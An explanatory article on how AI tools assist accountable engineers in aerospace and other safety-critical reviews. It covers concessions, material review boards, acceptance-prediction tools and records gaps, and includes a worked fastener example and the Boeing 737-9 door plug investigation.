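# AI tools and accountable engineers in safety-critical engineering review

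## Who decides in an engineering review, and what an AI tool can do for them

In an engineering review, qualified people decide what to do about something that does not, or may not, meet its requirements, such as a part with a hole in the wrong place, an aircraft coming out of maintenance, a flaw in a reactor's pipework, or a batch of tablets with an odd test result. In aviation, nuclear power, railways and drug manufacturing, law or company procedure determines who may make that decision. The accountable person is the qualified individual who has this authority, signs for the decision and answers for it afterwards.

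AI tools now do part of the work that leads up to an engineer's signature. They collect documents, look for gaps in records, pick out unusual measurements and draft text. Adoption varies widely. *AI for Aerospace* (2026), a paper by the Aerospace Technology Institute (a British research funder) and the consultancy Capgemini, gives examples ranging from funded research projects to tools in daily use. It also reports that many manufacturers have yet to explore what AI could do for them.

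### One defect, from discovery to closure

Suppose a machine shop makes a bracket for an aircraft and drills one hole slightly too wide. An inspector measures the hole, compares it with the drawing and reports a nonconformance, which is a part, record or process that does not meet its specification. The inspector has authority only over that finding. Someone else has to decide whether an aircraft can safely fly with the bracket, which depends on loads and materials. Until then, the shop has to keep anyone from installing the bracket by accident. Under NASA's *MSFC Material Review System* (2020), an instruction for the Marshall Space Flight Center with an expiry date in June 2025, staff kept such items in a locked store that only review board members and specialists they escorted could enter.

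Next, someone gathers the evidence: the drawing, the measurement, the material certificate, the loads on the bracket, and the history of similar faults and engineers' decisions on them.

The next step is the disposition, the decision on what to do with the item. The four usual choices are scrap, rework, repair and use as is. Rework brings the part back into full conformity. A repair, in NASA's definition, makes the part acceptable although it still departs from the drawing in some respect. Re-drilling cannot fix this bracket because the hole is already too wide. The shop could press a sleeve into the hole, which would be a repair if the drawing shows no sleeve, or an engineer could show that the extra width does not matter, and the bracket could be used as is. Marshall required a material review board to approve both repair and use as is. Both leave a departure from the drawing in service,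 so someone has to judge whether it is harmless.

A material review board has the authority to decide on nonconforming items. In an undated column in Cutting Tool Engineering, a board member lists the usual participants as quality, design engineering, manufacturing engineering, purchasing and machining, who meet daily where the rejected parts are kept. Marshall's central board was more formal. Its chair came from the safety directorate, and its four voting members came from the engineering directorate, representing materials, stress, mechanical manufacturing and electrical manufacturing. Members had to sign only if the defect involved their discipline. Signatories also printed their names, and the chair decided if the members could not agree.

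A defect that still affected safety, reliability or the fit with other hardware after all remedial work typically needed a separate request for a deviation, which was outside the board's authority. Board members could comment on the proposed remedy, but NASA forbade them to record their comments as a disposition. The rule is sensible because readers could otherwise mistake the comments for an authorized approval.

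Often the manufacturer does not have the authority to decide what happens to a faulty part. Boeing's conditions for suppliers (2017) allowed a shop that built to Boeing's drawings to choose only between rework and scrap. The shop had to refer use as is and repair to Boeing. A supplier that had designed the part itself, to Boeing's specification, could accept a fault in its own design features if fit, form, function, reliability and safety did not suffer, except in critical or flight safety parts. A machine shop may know exactly how a hole came to be too wide, but judging whether the part is still usable requires the designer's knowledge of what the hole is for.

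If the designer accepts the bracket despite the fault, the formal permission to use or release it is called a concession. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Concession* reproduces the definition from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international standard for quality vocabulary; ISO (2026) has since published a new edition. Under the 2015 definition, a concession generally covers a limited quantity or period and a specific use, so permission for this bracket does not extend to the next one.

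Deciding what to do with the bracket also does not explain why the hole was too wide. An investigation establishes the root cause, which is the cause whose removal would prevent the failure from recurring. If the drill guide is worn, the shop could scrap this bracket and still produce another bad one. The US nuclear quality rules, Appendix B to Part 50 in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), require plants to determine the cause of any significant quality problem and act to prevent it from recurring, although they do not use the phrase "root cause".

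Finally, someone records all of this. Under the same appendix, an inspection record must at least identify the inspector or data recorder, the type of observation, the result, whether the result was acceptable, and the action taken on any deficiency. These minimum requirements for nuclear inspection records do not include why the inspector found a result acceptable. A rationale record also contains the reasons for the decision and the evidence for them.

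Aircraft maintenance follows a similar pattern under other names. EASA's *roles and responsibilities of personnel involved in aircraft line and base maintenance* (2023), a policy paper from the European Union's aviation safety agency, separates three roles in the heavy maintenance of large aircraft. Mechanics sign off the tasks they did, and licensed support staff verify the work as it proceeds. Certifying staff have the authority to sign that maintenance was done properly and that the aircraft may return to service. Before issuing the certificate of release, they confirm that the mechanics have completed or properly deferred everything on the order, and they consider the aircraft's general condition. EASA explains elsewhere that an inspector who looks for hidden cracks with ultrasound or similar methods also signs the work order, while appropriately qualified staff release the aircraft.

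In a drug factory, the quality unit has the authority. The eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives it the power to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished products, as well as the procedures and specifications that affect them. The eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the unit to review the production records before the company releases a batch, and requires a thorough investigation of any unexplained discrepancy. The regulations assign these duties to a unit rather than an individual, but the company must put the unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing.

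### Why the doer does not approve the work

The eCFR's *§ 121.371 Required inspection personnel* requires American airlines to keep a current list of the people who may perform certain inspections, with each person's name, job title and permitted inspections. The airline must also tell each of them in writing how far their authority extends. Nobody may inspect work they performed themselves, and the nuclear rules prohibit this too.

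One reason for this is that a machinist who misread the drawing while drilling will probably misread it again while checking. He and his manager may also want the job finished, which is why the nuclear rules require quality staff to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Nor does skill in drilling a hole qualify someone to calculate the stress around it. Finally, if the person is named on a list, an auditor can look up their training, ask what they examined, and find out whether the decision was within their authority.

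The separation has exceptions. EASA lets a mechanic with task training carry out minor scheduled maintenance and fix simple defects, then release the aircraft alone. Such a mechanic may certify only work that he or she did personally. So regulators relax the principle when the task is simple enough, and the case for a check by a second person grows stronger as the judgement gets harder.

Software cannot hold any of these roles, because each requires a person with a licence, training or delegated authority, but it can change the material that person works on.

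### Five kinds of task for a tool

A tool in an engineering review may assemble evidence, detect missing fields, flag patterns, recommend a decision, or act without review. European aviation regulators are proposing their own scale for AI assistance, and the Aerospace Technology Institute uses three related measures: autonomy (how far a system makes decisions without outside direction), agency (its capacity to act on them) and authority (the limits on what it may do). A tool that only fetches documents scores close to zero on all three, but it can still greatly influence the outcome, as a few invented examples about the bracket show.

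*Assembling evidence.* The engineer asks for earlier concessions on the same kind of hole, and the tool returns five, all approvals. It misses a sixth case, a refusal that a clerk had filed under an old part number. The engineer reads the five carefully, reasons correctly from them and approves the bracket, with no way to tell from those documents that one is missing. Ranking can have nearly the same effect if the refusal is fortieth in the list and a busy person reads only the first ten.

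A tool that detects missing fields can confirm that a file contains a measurement, a material certificate and a signature, and mark the file complete even if the measurement belongs to the wrong hole. It also finds only the gaps someone has set it up to look for, so if nobody opened a record for a piece of work, there is no empty field to detect. A reviewer who takes "complete" to mean "correct" will turn their attention elsewhere.

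In *How Data and AI Are Reshaping the Work of Aerospace Quality Engineers*, Whittington (2025) describes inspection software that flags images for engineers, who review them and decide what the patterns mean for the process. Michael Sternowski, who advises the inspection software company Instrumental, told her that "every finding still has to be reviewed and dispositioned by a qualified person". If the software flags twelve of four thousand images, this rule does not cover a crack in one of the other 3,988, because the crack never becomes a finding. Most of the people in Whittington's article work for vendors or advise them, so their statements are better evidence of how they intend the tools to work than of what happens on a shop floor.

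A recommendation influences the engineer more obviously. When the tool proposes "use as is" and drafts a justification, she starts by looking for reasons to reject that answer instead of having to form her own view. The Aerospace Technology Institute lists the ability to recommend actions among the emerging features of Rolls-Royce's Intelligent Borescope, a camera system for inspecting turbine blades inside an engine.

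A tool acts without review when it passes a part or closes a report and nobody checks the result. In practice, this can be hard to distinguish from the other tasks. Lincode, another vendor in Whittington's article, builds systems that send a result to manual review when the model's confidence falls below a set threshold. If nobody checks the results above the threshold, the tool is acting without review on those parts, and the important human decision was where to set the threshold. Someone whose name is on none of the inspection records may have made that decision months earlier.

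### Accountability and control

An engineer is accountable for a decision if they must answer for it, and in control of it if they have the time, information and competence to decide otherwise. An engineer can be accountable for a decision without being in control of it. For example, an engineer who must sign eighty machine-drafted dispositions before the end of a shift is accountable for all of them but controls few, because there is too little time to assess each one.

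Much of the regulation above is an attempt to keep them together, and EASA is the most specific about what this requires. In its policy paper, verification consists of monitoring the work, assisting the people who do it (which includes asking them questions), and checking the records, the aircraft and the finished tasks. The amount of verification needed depends on the complexity and criticality of the task and on the mechanics' experience and fatigue. Some is always required, and it cannot consist of paperwork alone or be done remotely. Certifying staff also have the final say if they want to check more, for any reason, until they are fully satisfied. EASA was writing about supervising mechanics and was not considering software, so the comparison with AI tools is limited. Still, a reviewer who reads a tool's summary and never opens the documents behind it is doing something close to the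 paper-only verification that EASA rules out.

Commercial advice sometimes discourages users from overriding AI tools. The Aerospace Technology Institute concludes that for adoption of CAM Assist, a program from the British company CloudNC that generates instructions for machine tools, to succeed, users must trust the output and "resist the urge to override it", even where they would have done the job differently. In the same paper, the Institute also wants maintenance staff to know when to trust, challenge or override an AI output, and warns that over-reliance erodes expertise. The two pieces of advice are compatible up to a point. CloudNC's partners test the machining programs on real metal, which has a fair chance of revealing a bad one. But a bad concession may be discovered only in service, so a habit of not overriding the tool could be dangerous there.

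Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have prevailed, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. How strong this tendency is among engineers is a question for experiments, but the possibility alone makes a signature ambiguous. Sternowski told Whittington that auditors need "a record of who reviewed what and when". Such a record can show that a qualified person had the file at a certain time, but not that this person looked beyond what the tool supplied or would have had the time and knowledge to refuse.

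The rules on authority determine only who may sign. Whether a signature represents a real judgement depends on what the tool did, what the accountable person examined independently of it, whether that person could in practice have decided differently, and what reasons they recorded.

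## Defective aerospace parts: AI assistants and the approval of concessions

An engineer deciding whether to approve a concession often starts by looking up colleagues' decisions on similar parts. Large manufacturers have decades of these decisions on file. Some now use AI to search the files, and developers have proposed tools that also predict whether a concession will be accepted and draft the reasons for accepting it.

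### What the companies say about their tools

GE Aerospace, which makes aircraft engines, has an AI assistant for engineers who evaluate nonconforming new parts. According to GE Aerospace's *Generative AI*, an undated company slide, 35% of engineering time goes to deciding whether to use such parts as is, repair them or scrap them. The company trained the assistant on data on 30 years of nonconforming hardware and added drawings, specifications, design record books and engine service manuals. It says the assistant gives engineers the full dataset on a part, makes evaluations more consistent and saves "thousands of hours".

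These are company claims, and the slide does not include a method, a definition of "engineering time", or the period over which the hours accumulate. If the 35% applied to a thousand engineers who each work 1,800 hours a year, evaluations would take 630,000 hours a year, and a saving of 6,000 hours would be about 1% of that. The slide's wording could also fit a much larger saving.

GE Aerospace's *AI in Action*, a page on the company's website, describes the assistant as a tool "to inspect new parts", which is a different job from deciding what to do with a part that has failed inspection. The page also states that human experts make the final decisions. Neither description makes clear whether the engineer receives a set of documents, a summary or a recommended disposition, so it is hard to judge how much the assistant influences those decisions. (GE Aerospace has a separate project for searching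 aircraft maintenance records, which Alhart (2024), in *GE Aerospace Teams Up with Microsoft and Accenture to Unveil Generative AI-Powered Solution*, announced.)

Boeing worked with the software company Authentise on ThreadsDoc, a tool for the related task of drafting technical data packages. A technical data package is the set of documents that tells a manufacturer how to make a part and what it must withstand. A concession permits a departure from what the package specifies, but preparing either one requires finding the right specifications and the reasoning behind them. Simon McCaldin of Authentise told the trade publication 3D Printing Industry that a package takes 120 to 150 hours, even for fairly simple assemblies. With ThreadsDoc, engineers choose which conversations and documents to draw on and write an instruction for each section. The program then assembles a draft, but the engineer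 is still responsible for sign-off. Authentise says the program also flags sections where the content looks weak or missing and suggests bringing in experts to fill them.

Boeing estimates that the tool will save about $8 million in its first year. The inputs appear in Wegner (2026), in *From Engineering Context to Governed Action*, a slide presentation by Authentise's chief executive: a backlog of about 200 parts, 120 to 150 hours for each, a 90% reduction, and engineers who cost about $300 an hour. Using the upper figure for hours,

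200 × 150 × 0.9 × $300 = $8.1 million,

which is exactly the saving on the slide. At 120 hours it would be about $6.5 million. The figure is therefore a projection from assumptions, and its accuracy depends mostly on the 90%. That reduction leaves 12 to 15 hours per package for everything else, including the human review that, according to the same slide, the tool does not eliminate. Authentise's *Agile Engineering*, a marketing page, nevertheless promises reports with "zero manual effort". An engineer who took that literally would sign packages without checking them.

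### How a tool finds similar cases

Software that retrieves past cases to help engineers resolve nonconformances is older than language models. *A Case-Based Reasoning Solution to the Problem of Redundant Resolutions of Nonconformances* (Brown and Lewis, 1991) describes a shipbuilder with some 35,000 nonconformances a year. When no standard repair applied, an engineer asked colleagues, found a solution and documented it where few others would see it. The next engineer with the same problem usually started from scratch. The company first tried to write its experts' knowledge down as rules, but the system could not handle problems the rules did not cover. In 1990 the company introduced a system that stored past reports as cases and retrieved the ones closest to the new problem.

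*Digital Thread for Non-Conformities in Aerospace Product Manufacturing Lifecycle* (2025), a white paper from the Indian technology company Infosys, describes a modern equivalent called Concession Guru. The tool splits old concession reports into passages, extracts details such as the material and part type, and indexes them. Such systems usually store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a new request arrives, the tool searches for the most similar old passages, applies further rules, and uses a knowledge graph, which stores links between items. It then passes the best matches to the engineer or to another program.

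A search can compare only recorded information. Infosys lists the mandatory information for each kind of defect. For an unwanted hole, it is the diameter, length and width, and for damage at the edge of a hole, it includes the depth and relative location. The list does not include the load on the part at the defect. Stress engineers assess the load later in Infosys's workflow, but a search based only on the mandatory information would match defects by shape and position, regardless of load.

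Brown and Lewis recognised this problem, arguing that a repair that worked for one part may not work for another that is similar only in irrelevant ways. Their simplest measure of similarity can also give one property too much influence. In their example, they treat height and weight as coordinates, so a part with height 6 and weight 100 is about 10 units from a part with height 5 and weight 110. Nearly all of that distance comes from the weight. By the same measure, a part with height 1 and weight 100 would be only 5 units from the first part and would count as more similar to it, despite being one sixth as tall.

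To remedy this, they had expert engineers specify which attributes mattered for which problem, such as the manufacturer for a leak in a certain type of valve. They acknowledged that the experts' rules were not always accurate.

Newer search methods still return different matches. Pocheva's 2025 master's thesis, *Enhancing Issue Tracking Efficiency with AI-Driven Natural Language Processing*, compared search methods on engineering issue reports at the chip manufacturer NXP. One method ranked reports by shared words and another by embeddings. They found overlapping but different sets of related issues, so an engineer who used only one would have missed some of them. Experts rated the matches that both methods found as useful in over 70% of cases. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, often rated matches higher than the engineers did, so a developer who lets a language model grade search results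 may get too favourable a picture. Finding useful matches may be harder still for aircraft repairs. *A novel case-based reasoning framework for civil aircraft structural maintenance* (2026) proposes a new method for repairs outside the manual because existing systems often handle them poorly.

Another problem is that a ranked search returns a nearest case even if nothing in the archive is close. *LOGIC* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on requests to change aircraft electrical systems, suggests that a system should report a result only if it has a valid selection of changes to work from. It should abstain if it cannot establish what the changes are, and reject unusable output. In either case, it should not give the engineer an empty "no impact" report, because the engineer could conclude that someone had evaluated the consequences. A concession tool could likewise state that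 it found no comparable case. Abstaining leaves engineers with more requests to handle themselves, and in the benchmark it did not prevent failures on requests with conflicting constraints.

### Predicting acceptance

Concession Guru also includes a model that predicts whether a request will be accepted. The model bases its prediction on the material, the type of deviation, the functional impact and the outcomes of similar cases, and produces a confidence score. Infosys says this enables engineers and quality staff "to focus only on cases that need further intervention". A language model then drafts the concession report, including a recommended disposition and an "engineering rationale".

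Two of the white paper's authors later wrote *Agentic Digital Thread for Managing the Non-Conformities in Manufacturing of Aerospace Products* (Veluri and Gopala Krishnan, 2026), which proposes a version in which AI agents coordinate the work. Its abstract claims that the system predicts acceptance "with high confidence", but neither the abstract nor the white paper gives test results. A model can also be highly confident and wrong. If engineers follow Infosys's advice and concentrate on the low-scoring requests, the tool comes close to acting without review on the high-scoring ones, even if someone signs every request.

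The nearest thing to an independent measurement comes from defence electronics. In *Predictive Model for Electrical Assembly Manufacturing Defect Dispositions*, Rodriguez (2022) used 22,508 records from a plant to predict whether engineers would rework, replace, retest or scrap an assembly flagged as defective, or decide that it had no defect. The best model agreed with the engineers 89% of the time, but always predicting minor rework, the most common decision, would have been right 68% of the time. On balanced accuracy, which gives each type of decision equal weight, the model scored 72%, against 17% for always predicting minor rework. The model had therefore found real patterns, but it did worse on the rarer decisions. The thesis's summary does not list "use as is" as a category, although that decision matters most for concessions.

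Rodriguez's model was counted as correct when it agreed with the engineer, and a model that predicts acceptance would be judged the same way. The main objection to such models is that training on past approvals teaches them what engineers approved, which may differ from what was safe. Nobody knows how close most accepted parts came to failing. A part may have survived because the engineer was right, or because it was never under a load that would have broken it.

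A concession can be approved without adequate evidence that the parts are safe, as one at Rolls-Royce was. In November 2010 an engine on a Qantas A380 burst in flight over Indonesia. The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, found that Rolls-Royce had made an oil pipe in the engine with too thin a wall. The pipe cracked, the leaking oil caught fire, and a turbine disc separated from its shaft and burst. Rolls-Royce had earlier processed a retrospective concession, which covers parts already delivered, for misaligned pipes of this type. The ATSB found that the statistical analysis behind the concession did not adequately represent the engines in service, and that the wording on the form did not effectively convey the uncertainty to the people who assessed and approved it. The procedure also required approval from the chief engineer and the business quality director, but neither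 had approved the concession.

Rolls-Royce then audited its other retrospective concessions. ATSB's *Chief Engineer and Business Quality Director review of retrospective concessions* reports that only 7 of the 138 concessions one business unit raised between 2009 and 2011 complied with company procedures. The responsible managers reviewed the non-compliant ones but found no safety concern apart from the oil pipes. A model trained to predict acceptance from such files might have been right about almost every part, but the files contained nothing to distinguish the dangerous concession from the harmless ones.

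The archive also includes only parts for which someone requested a concession. If engineers scrap hopeless parts without making a request, the archived cases are mostly promising ones, which partly explains the high acceptance rate. Once a tool starts predicting acceptance, people may submit weaker requests, and the old rate would not apply to them. Infosys's tool also adds each approved case to its archive. If engineers approve a part because its score was high, that approval can raise the scores of later parts, even though nobody has learned anything new about those parts' strength.

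The best reply is that precedent makes decisions more consistent. Without it, whether a defective part is approved for flight may depend on which engineer is on duty. An old approval may also rest on a stress calculation or a test that would take weeks to repeat. The Rolls-Royce audit gives this argument some support, since nearly all the earlier decisions held up on review. A prediction could also serve as a check on the engineer. If the tool predicts a refusal and she is about to approve, she has a reason to look again.

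Consistency is a good reason to retrieve old cases, but a weaker reason to score new ones. It is valuable if the old decision was sound and the new part resembles the old one in the ways that made that decision sound. Otherwise it spreads a mistake across a fleet. An engineer can check both conditions by reading the old calculation, but not from a score. The old cases should also include failures. Brown and Lewis designed their system to keep unsuccessful solutions and the reasons they failed, whereas the Infosys design directs the search towards "successful dispositions".

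### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A mechanic drills a hole for a 6.35 mm fastener in an aluminium fitting, with the centre of the hole 12.7 mm from the edge. The ratio of edge distance to fastener diameter is 12.7 / 6.35 = 2.0, which just meets an assumed design minimum of 2.0. The minimum exists because a fastener under load presses on the side of its hole and can tear through to the edge if there is too little material in between.

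The drill has scored the inside of the hole. To remove the damage, the shop wants to enlarge the hole and install a 7.14 mm fastener. The ratio would fall to 12.7 / 7.14 = 1.78, below the minimum, so the repair needs a concession.

The tool finds 14 similar concessions, 13 of which (93%) were accepted. It can supply the old reports with their calculations, the drawing, the material certificate, a table comparing the dimensions and, if its records include them, the loads. The engineer should open the single refusal first, because the reason for it may apply here. When she reads the 13 accepted cases, she finds that all were at positions that carry less load than this one.

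She now has to establish whether this hole can carry its own load. For a rough estimate, assume that the fitting is 2 mm thick and that its material has a shear strength of 280 newtons per square millimetre. To tear out, the fastener must shear the material along two lines from the hole to the edge. Each is about as long as the edge distance minus half the hole's diameter, or 12.7 − 3.57 = 9.13 mm. The strength is then

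2 × 9.13 × 2 × 280 ≈ 10,200 newtons.

The same calculation for the original hole gives about 10,700 newtons, so the repair reduces the strength by only 4%, even though the ratio falls by 11%. In the accepted cases, the fasteners carried at most 6,000 newtons, which left at least 70% to spare. Here the design load is 9,500 newtons, which leaves about 8%. At a load of 10,400 newtons, the original hole would be just strong enough, but the repaired one would not. A search that ignored loads would still return the same 14 cases and the same 93%.

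The estimate covers one way the part could fail. The engineer also has to check whether repeated loading could start a crack, whether the neighbouring fasteners are too close, and whether the larger hole removes all the damage. Then she has to find out who has the authority to waive the minimum.

Good service records for the 13 accepted parts would also be weak evidence that the repair is safe, because 13 is so few. If such parts failed one time in five under the same load as this one, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures among 13. The records would be even weaker evidence here because the accepted parts carried lower loads.

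### What the engineer should record

Suppose the crack analysis is satisfactory as long as someone inspects the hole regularly, and the engineer accepts the repair. Her rationale record could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for the invented hole |
|---|---|
| Evidence seen | Measurements of the hole; drawing and revision; material certificate; load report for this position; all 14 earlier concessions, including the refusal |
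| Tool output and version | The search request; the 14 results in order; the 93% acceptance rate; versions of the model and the archive; date |
| Calculation | Ratio of 1.78 against a minimum of 2.0; tear-out strength of 10,200 newtons against a load of 9,500; crack analysis, with its assumptions and author |
| Alternatives rejected | Original fastener size, because the damage would remain; reinforcing plate, because a neighbouring bracket leaves no room; scrap, because the analysis supports a repair |
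| Limits on use | This hole in this serial-numbered part only; repeat inspections at a stated interval; no further enlargement; new review if the design load rises |

The tool's version matters because the tool changes over time. Rajesh Iyengar, the chief executive of Lincode, told Whittington that companies must control versions of models and datasets as they do for machine-tool programs, or they lose track of how a result was produced. An archive of concessions changes whenever someone adds a case, so the same search may return different results a month later. If the tool abstains or its output is unusable, *LOGIC* recommends keeping the request, the candidates, any output and the reason processing stopped.

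Wegner proposes an audit trail that records the sources, the decision, the approver, the time and the downstream effects, and elsewhere in his slides he adds the reasoning. Recording rejected alternatives and limits on use would also help. The limits are especially important once a concession becomes a precedent. A later engineer who learns only that a colleague accepted a ratio of 1.78 may accept the same ratio at a position with a higher load, without knowing that the original part had only 8% to spare.

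Since Infosys's tool drafts an engineering rationale, an engineer could make the decision first and have the tool write the reasons afterwards. This would remove a useful check, because an engineer who has to explain why the hole is acceptable must find the load and will discover how small the margin is. A machine-written draft might cite 13 accepted precedents and describe the repair as consistent with them, which could all be true, without ever mentioning the load.

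Reasons written afterwards are also poor evidence of how someone made a decision. In the Qantas case, investigators could compare the statistical analysis with the concession form and see that the form did not convey the uncertainty. If a program had written a persuasive justification after the decision, the investigators could not have learned from it what the approvers had considered. Engineers who later found the concession in a search would have the same difficulty.

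People can invent reasons afterwards too, and an engineer in a hurry may write only "acceptable per stress analysis". A tool could help by formatting the record, checking its numbers against the source documents and pointing out missing entries. But the engineer should first write down the load, the calculation and the reasons for the decision, preferably before seeing the tool's recommendation, because it might sway her judgement.

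A feature in Authentise's collaboration software could help with this. According to 3D Printing Industry, a language model flags messages that read like decisions as engineers type them, and prompts the engineers to record the decisions. This can preserve the engineers' reasons in their own words at the time they give them, but it will miss anything they settle at a whiteboard or on a video call, two of the places where Wegner says such reasoning is now found.

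## Missing records: the Boeing 737-9 door plug

A later reader can at least find a decision that an engineer recorded with poor reasons, but if staff never record a piece of work, the next person on the job may not know that anyone did it. This happened in September 2023 at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, and it led to an accident less than four months later.

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9 was climbing away from Portland, Oregon, when a door plug came out of its side at about 14,800 feet. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an emergency exit. This one was about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), concludes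 that the four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

The Renton case is useful even though no AI tool failed there, because investigators established which records existed, which did not, and what people were writing elsewhere in the meantime.

### How the work went unrecorded

Boeing kept its formal build record in a system called CMES, which held the work instructions, defects, repairs and inspection sign-offs for each aircraft. Staff also used an informal log, the Shipside Action Tracker, to ask for help with problems and note progress. Log entries did not count as production records.

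On 1 September 2023 Boeing staff found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug. They entered the defect and a repair order in the build record and opened an item in the log. A supplier to Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, had installed the rivets, so Spirit's staff at Renton had to fix them. On 6 September a Spirit mechanic and inspector recorded that they had replaced the rivets. Boeing's quality staff noted the same day that the rivets were "just painted over". Spirit later explained that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another. Spirit then declared the damage acceptable, but Boeing rejected that too.

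To replace the rivets, someone had to remove the four bolts and open the plug. Only Boeing staff could do this, and Boeing's procedure required a removal record, but nobody created one. Such a record cancels the earlier acceptance of the part and lists the steps and inspections needed to restore it. On the evening of 17 September, after a senior manager had discussed access with the manager of the door team, a log entry read: "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." According to another entry at 07:00 the next morning, the door manager said that the "door is being opened by mechanic".

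The plug was open before 11:00 that day and was still open at 17:09 on 19 September. Someone then closed it without the bolts while no member of the door team was on duty. A photograph staff sent at about 18:39 shows the plug closed, with no bolts in the three visible positions. On 20 September a quality inspector gave the final sign-off for the plan that had led to the discovery of the rivets. She told investigators that she had checked that the rivet repair steps were signed but had not looked at the aircraft. By then wall panels covered the plug. A removal record would have required someone to inspect the closed plug, but there was no record, so nobody did.

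### Why nobody wrote the record

The NTSB never learned who opened or closed the plug. It determined that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that staff needed to follow the removal process consistently and correctly. It also found that ineffective oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, contributed.

Boeing's instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a removal record. Boeing had substantively revised it 11 times in ten years, and it featured in 16 regulatory compliance issues between 2018 and 2023. The door team trained on the job, without a task list or any documentation, and mainly on routine work. The team member who usually opened plugs was on leave both days, and none of the door staff on duty when the plug was opened had ever opened one.

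Boeing later searched its build records and found 62 earlier openings or removals of door plugs, on 28 aircraft, each with a removal record. The search could find only openings that someone had recorded, so it does not show that workers recorded every opening. After the accident, inspectors checked 169 other 737-9s and found all the bolts in place. This suggests that any other unrecorded openings ended with the bolts refitted, but it cannot show how many there were.

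### Three kinds of check

An *empty-field check* looks for blanks in an existing record, such as a missing signature or date. It would have found nothing at Renton, because the steps for the rivet repair were signed and there was no removal record to check. The inspector had in effect done this check by hand on 20 September and the plan had passed, so software would have reached the same result faster.

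The check would also have missed a subtler mistake in the same plan, because a wrongly applied stamp still fills the field. Boeing staff apply a "short stamp" to show that part of an operation is complete. They had stamped all but the final step without making clear which work remained around the plug. The NTSB concluded that correct stamping might have given someone a chance to notice the missing bolts.

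A *contradiction check* looks for records that cannot both be right. Boeing's formal records contained at least two such conflicts. One was a disagreement over whether Spirit had replaced the rivets, which Boeing's staff noticed. The other was that staff finished installing the cabin insulation on 1 September, although the plan that had to come first was still open. A program could have detected this second conflict from the build record alone. However, neither conflict concerned the bolts, and both arose more than a week before the plug was opened.

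An *absent-record check* looks for a record that should exist but does not, so it needs a reason to expect one, such as a rule. Replacing these rivets required opening the plug, which required a removal record, so the repair order should have had one attached. The quality inspector told investigators that the correct process would have been for an inspector to verify this when staff created the order. Software with the same rule could have flagged the missing record on 1 September, 17 days before the plug was opened. It would also have cast doubt on Spirit's entry of 6 September, because nobody could have replaced the rivets with the plug shut. However, someone has to write the rule in advance, and Boeing had recorded plug openings on only 15 aircraft at Renton since 2018, so a rule covering this job was unlikely.

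The other possible reason is that the work left a trace somewhere else. In a 2024 statement that Good Morning America published, Boeing said that if the removal was undocumented, "there would be no documentation to share". That was true of the removal record, but investigators reconstructed the sequence from the informal log, text messages, photographs, timecards and records of who had entered the fuselage.

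### Counterfactual: comparing the log with the build record

A program might have caught the missing removal record, although the NTSB did not test this. If it had read each new log entry, picked out statements that someone was opening or removing a part, and searched the build record for a matching removal record, it could have flagged the entry at 07:00 on 18 September. The plug stayed open for at least another 34 hours, so even if the program had waited half a day for the paperwork, staff would have had time to act before anyone closed the plug.

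The program would have had to interpret the entry correctly, though. The entry refers to a "door". The team lead whom the manager asked to open it at first thought he only had to turn a handle, and a supervisor had to find out whether this fuselage had a door or a plug. A program would have needed the same information. It might also have taken the previous evening's entry, which said that a removal record had to come first, as a sign that someone was taking care of the record. If the developers had made the program flag every mention of access or opening, staff might have received so many false alarms that they stopped reading them.

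The log was also unusually informative because the two companies had argued about the rivets for more than two weeks and the issue had gone up through three levels of management. If a mechanic removes a panel for ten minutes and tells nobody, there is no log entry to compare.

Someone would then have had to act on the flag. Managers already had a written reminder about the removal record, so sending them the same message again might have changed nothing. A flag would have been more useful to a quality inspector with the authority to withhold a sign-off. In the build record, a plan with an unresolved problem linked to it stays open until someone clears the problem. If the program had linked its flag to the plan, the inspector could not have completed the plan on 20 September until someone had cleared the flag. This would have helped only if that person had looked at the plug, because they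 could also have cleared the flag by writing a removal record from memory and signing it.

Board member Michael Graham wrote in a statement attached to the report that he was sceptical that Boeing's systems at the time would have prevented a similar accident, even if staff had documented this removal and refitted the bolts.

Boeing has since revised the instruction and allows only people with additional training to start a removal record. This should improve the records that staff create, but it could also tempt staff on a shift without a trained person to do a removal without a record. Boeing and Spirit have also developed a design change that depends less on paperwork. It keeps the removed bolts hanging beside the plug on lanyards, and adds retention devices that prevent anyone from fitting the wall panels until the devices are engaged. In May 2025, Boeing expected to introduce the change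 on new aircraft in 2026, once it was certified.

### Tools that look for gaps in maintenance records

Commercial tools for finding gaps in records are mostly for aircraft already in service. When a leased aircraft moves from one airline to another, its owner needs proof of the maintenance done on it, and staff can spend days or weeks going through the documents. GE Aerospace's GenAI Assistant, developed with Microsoft and Accenture, is meant to shorten this search. Alhart says the tool can alert airlines and lessors to "gaps in critical documents".

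Aviation Week's *GE Aerospace Develops AI Maintenance Records Tool* describes a typical query. A user asks about an airworthiness directive, which is a mandatory safety instruction from a regulator, and the tool returns a summary, the related work orders, and either the completion status or the interval for repeat inspections. Directives suit a check for missing records well because the regulator publishes them, so the list of what should be in the file comes from outside it. No such list exists for unplanned work like opening the door plug.

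The assistant was then still a proof of concept, with readiness planned for 2025. The leasing company Carlyle Aviation Partners had tried it, and GE said the first results showed savings of several hours. Neither account gives an error rate. In July 2026 GE Aerospace (2026) announced a five-year agreement for the lessor ABL Aviation to use its records platform, which stores, searches and transfers documents. The announcement does not mention AI or gap detection, so it does not show that the assistant is in routine use. Avtrac (2025) announced a proof of concept that lets users question aircraft records in ordinary language, and Derber, in *MRO Memo*, reports that the asset manager Airborne Capital has teamed up with an AI platform to review technical records.

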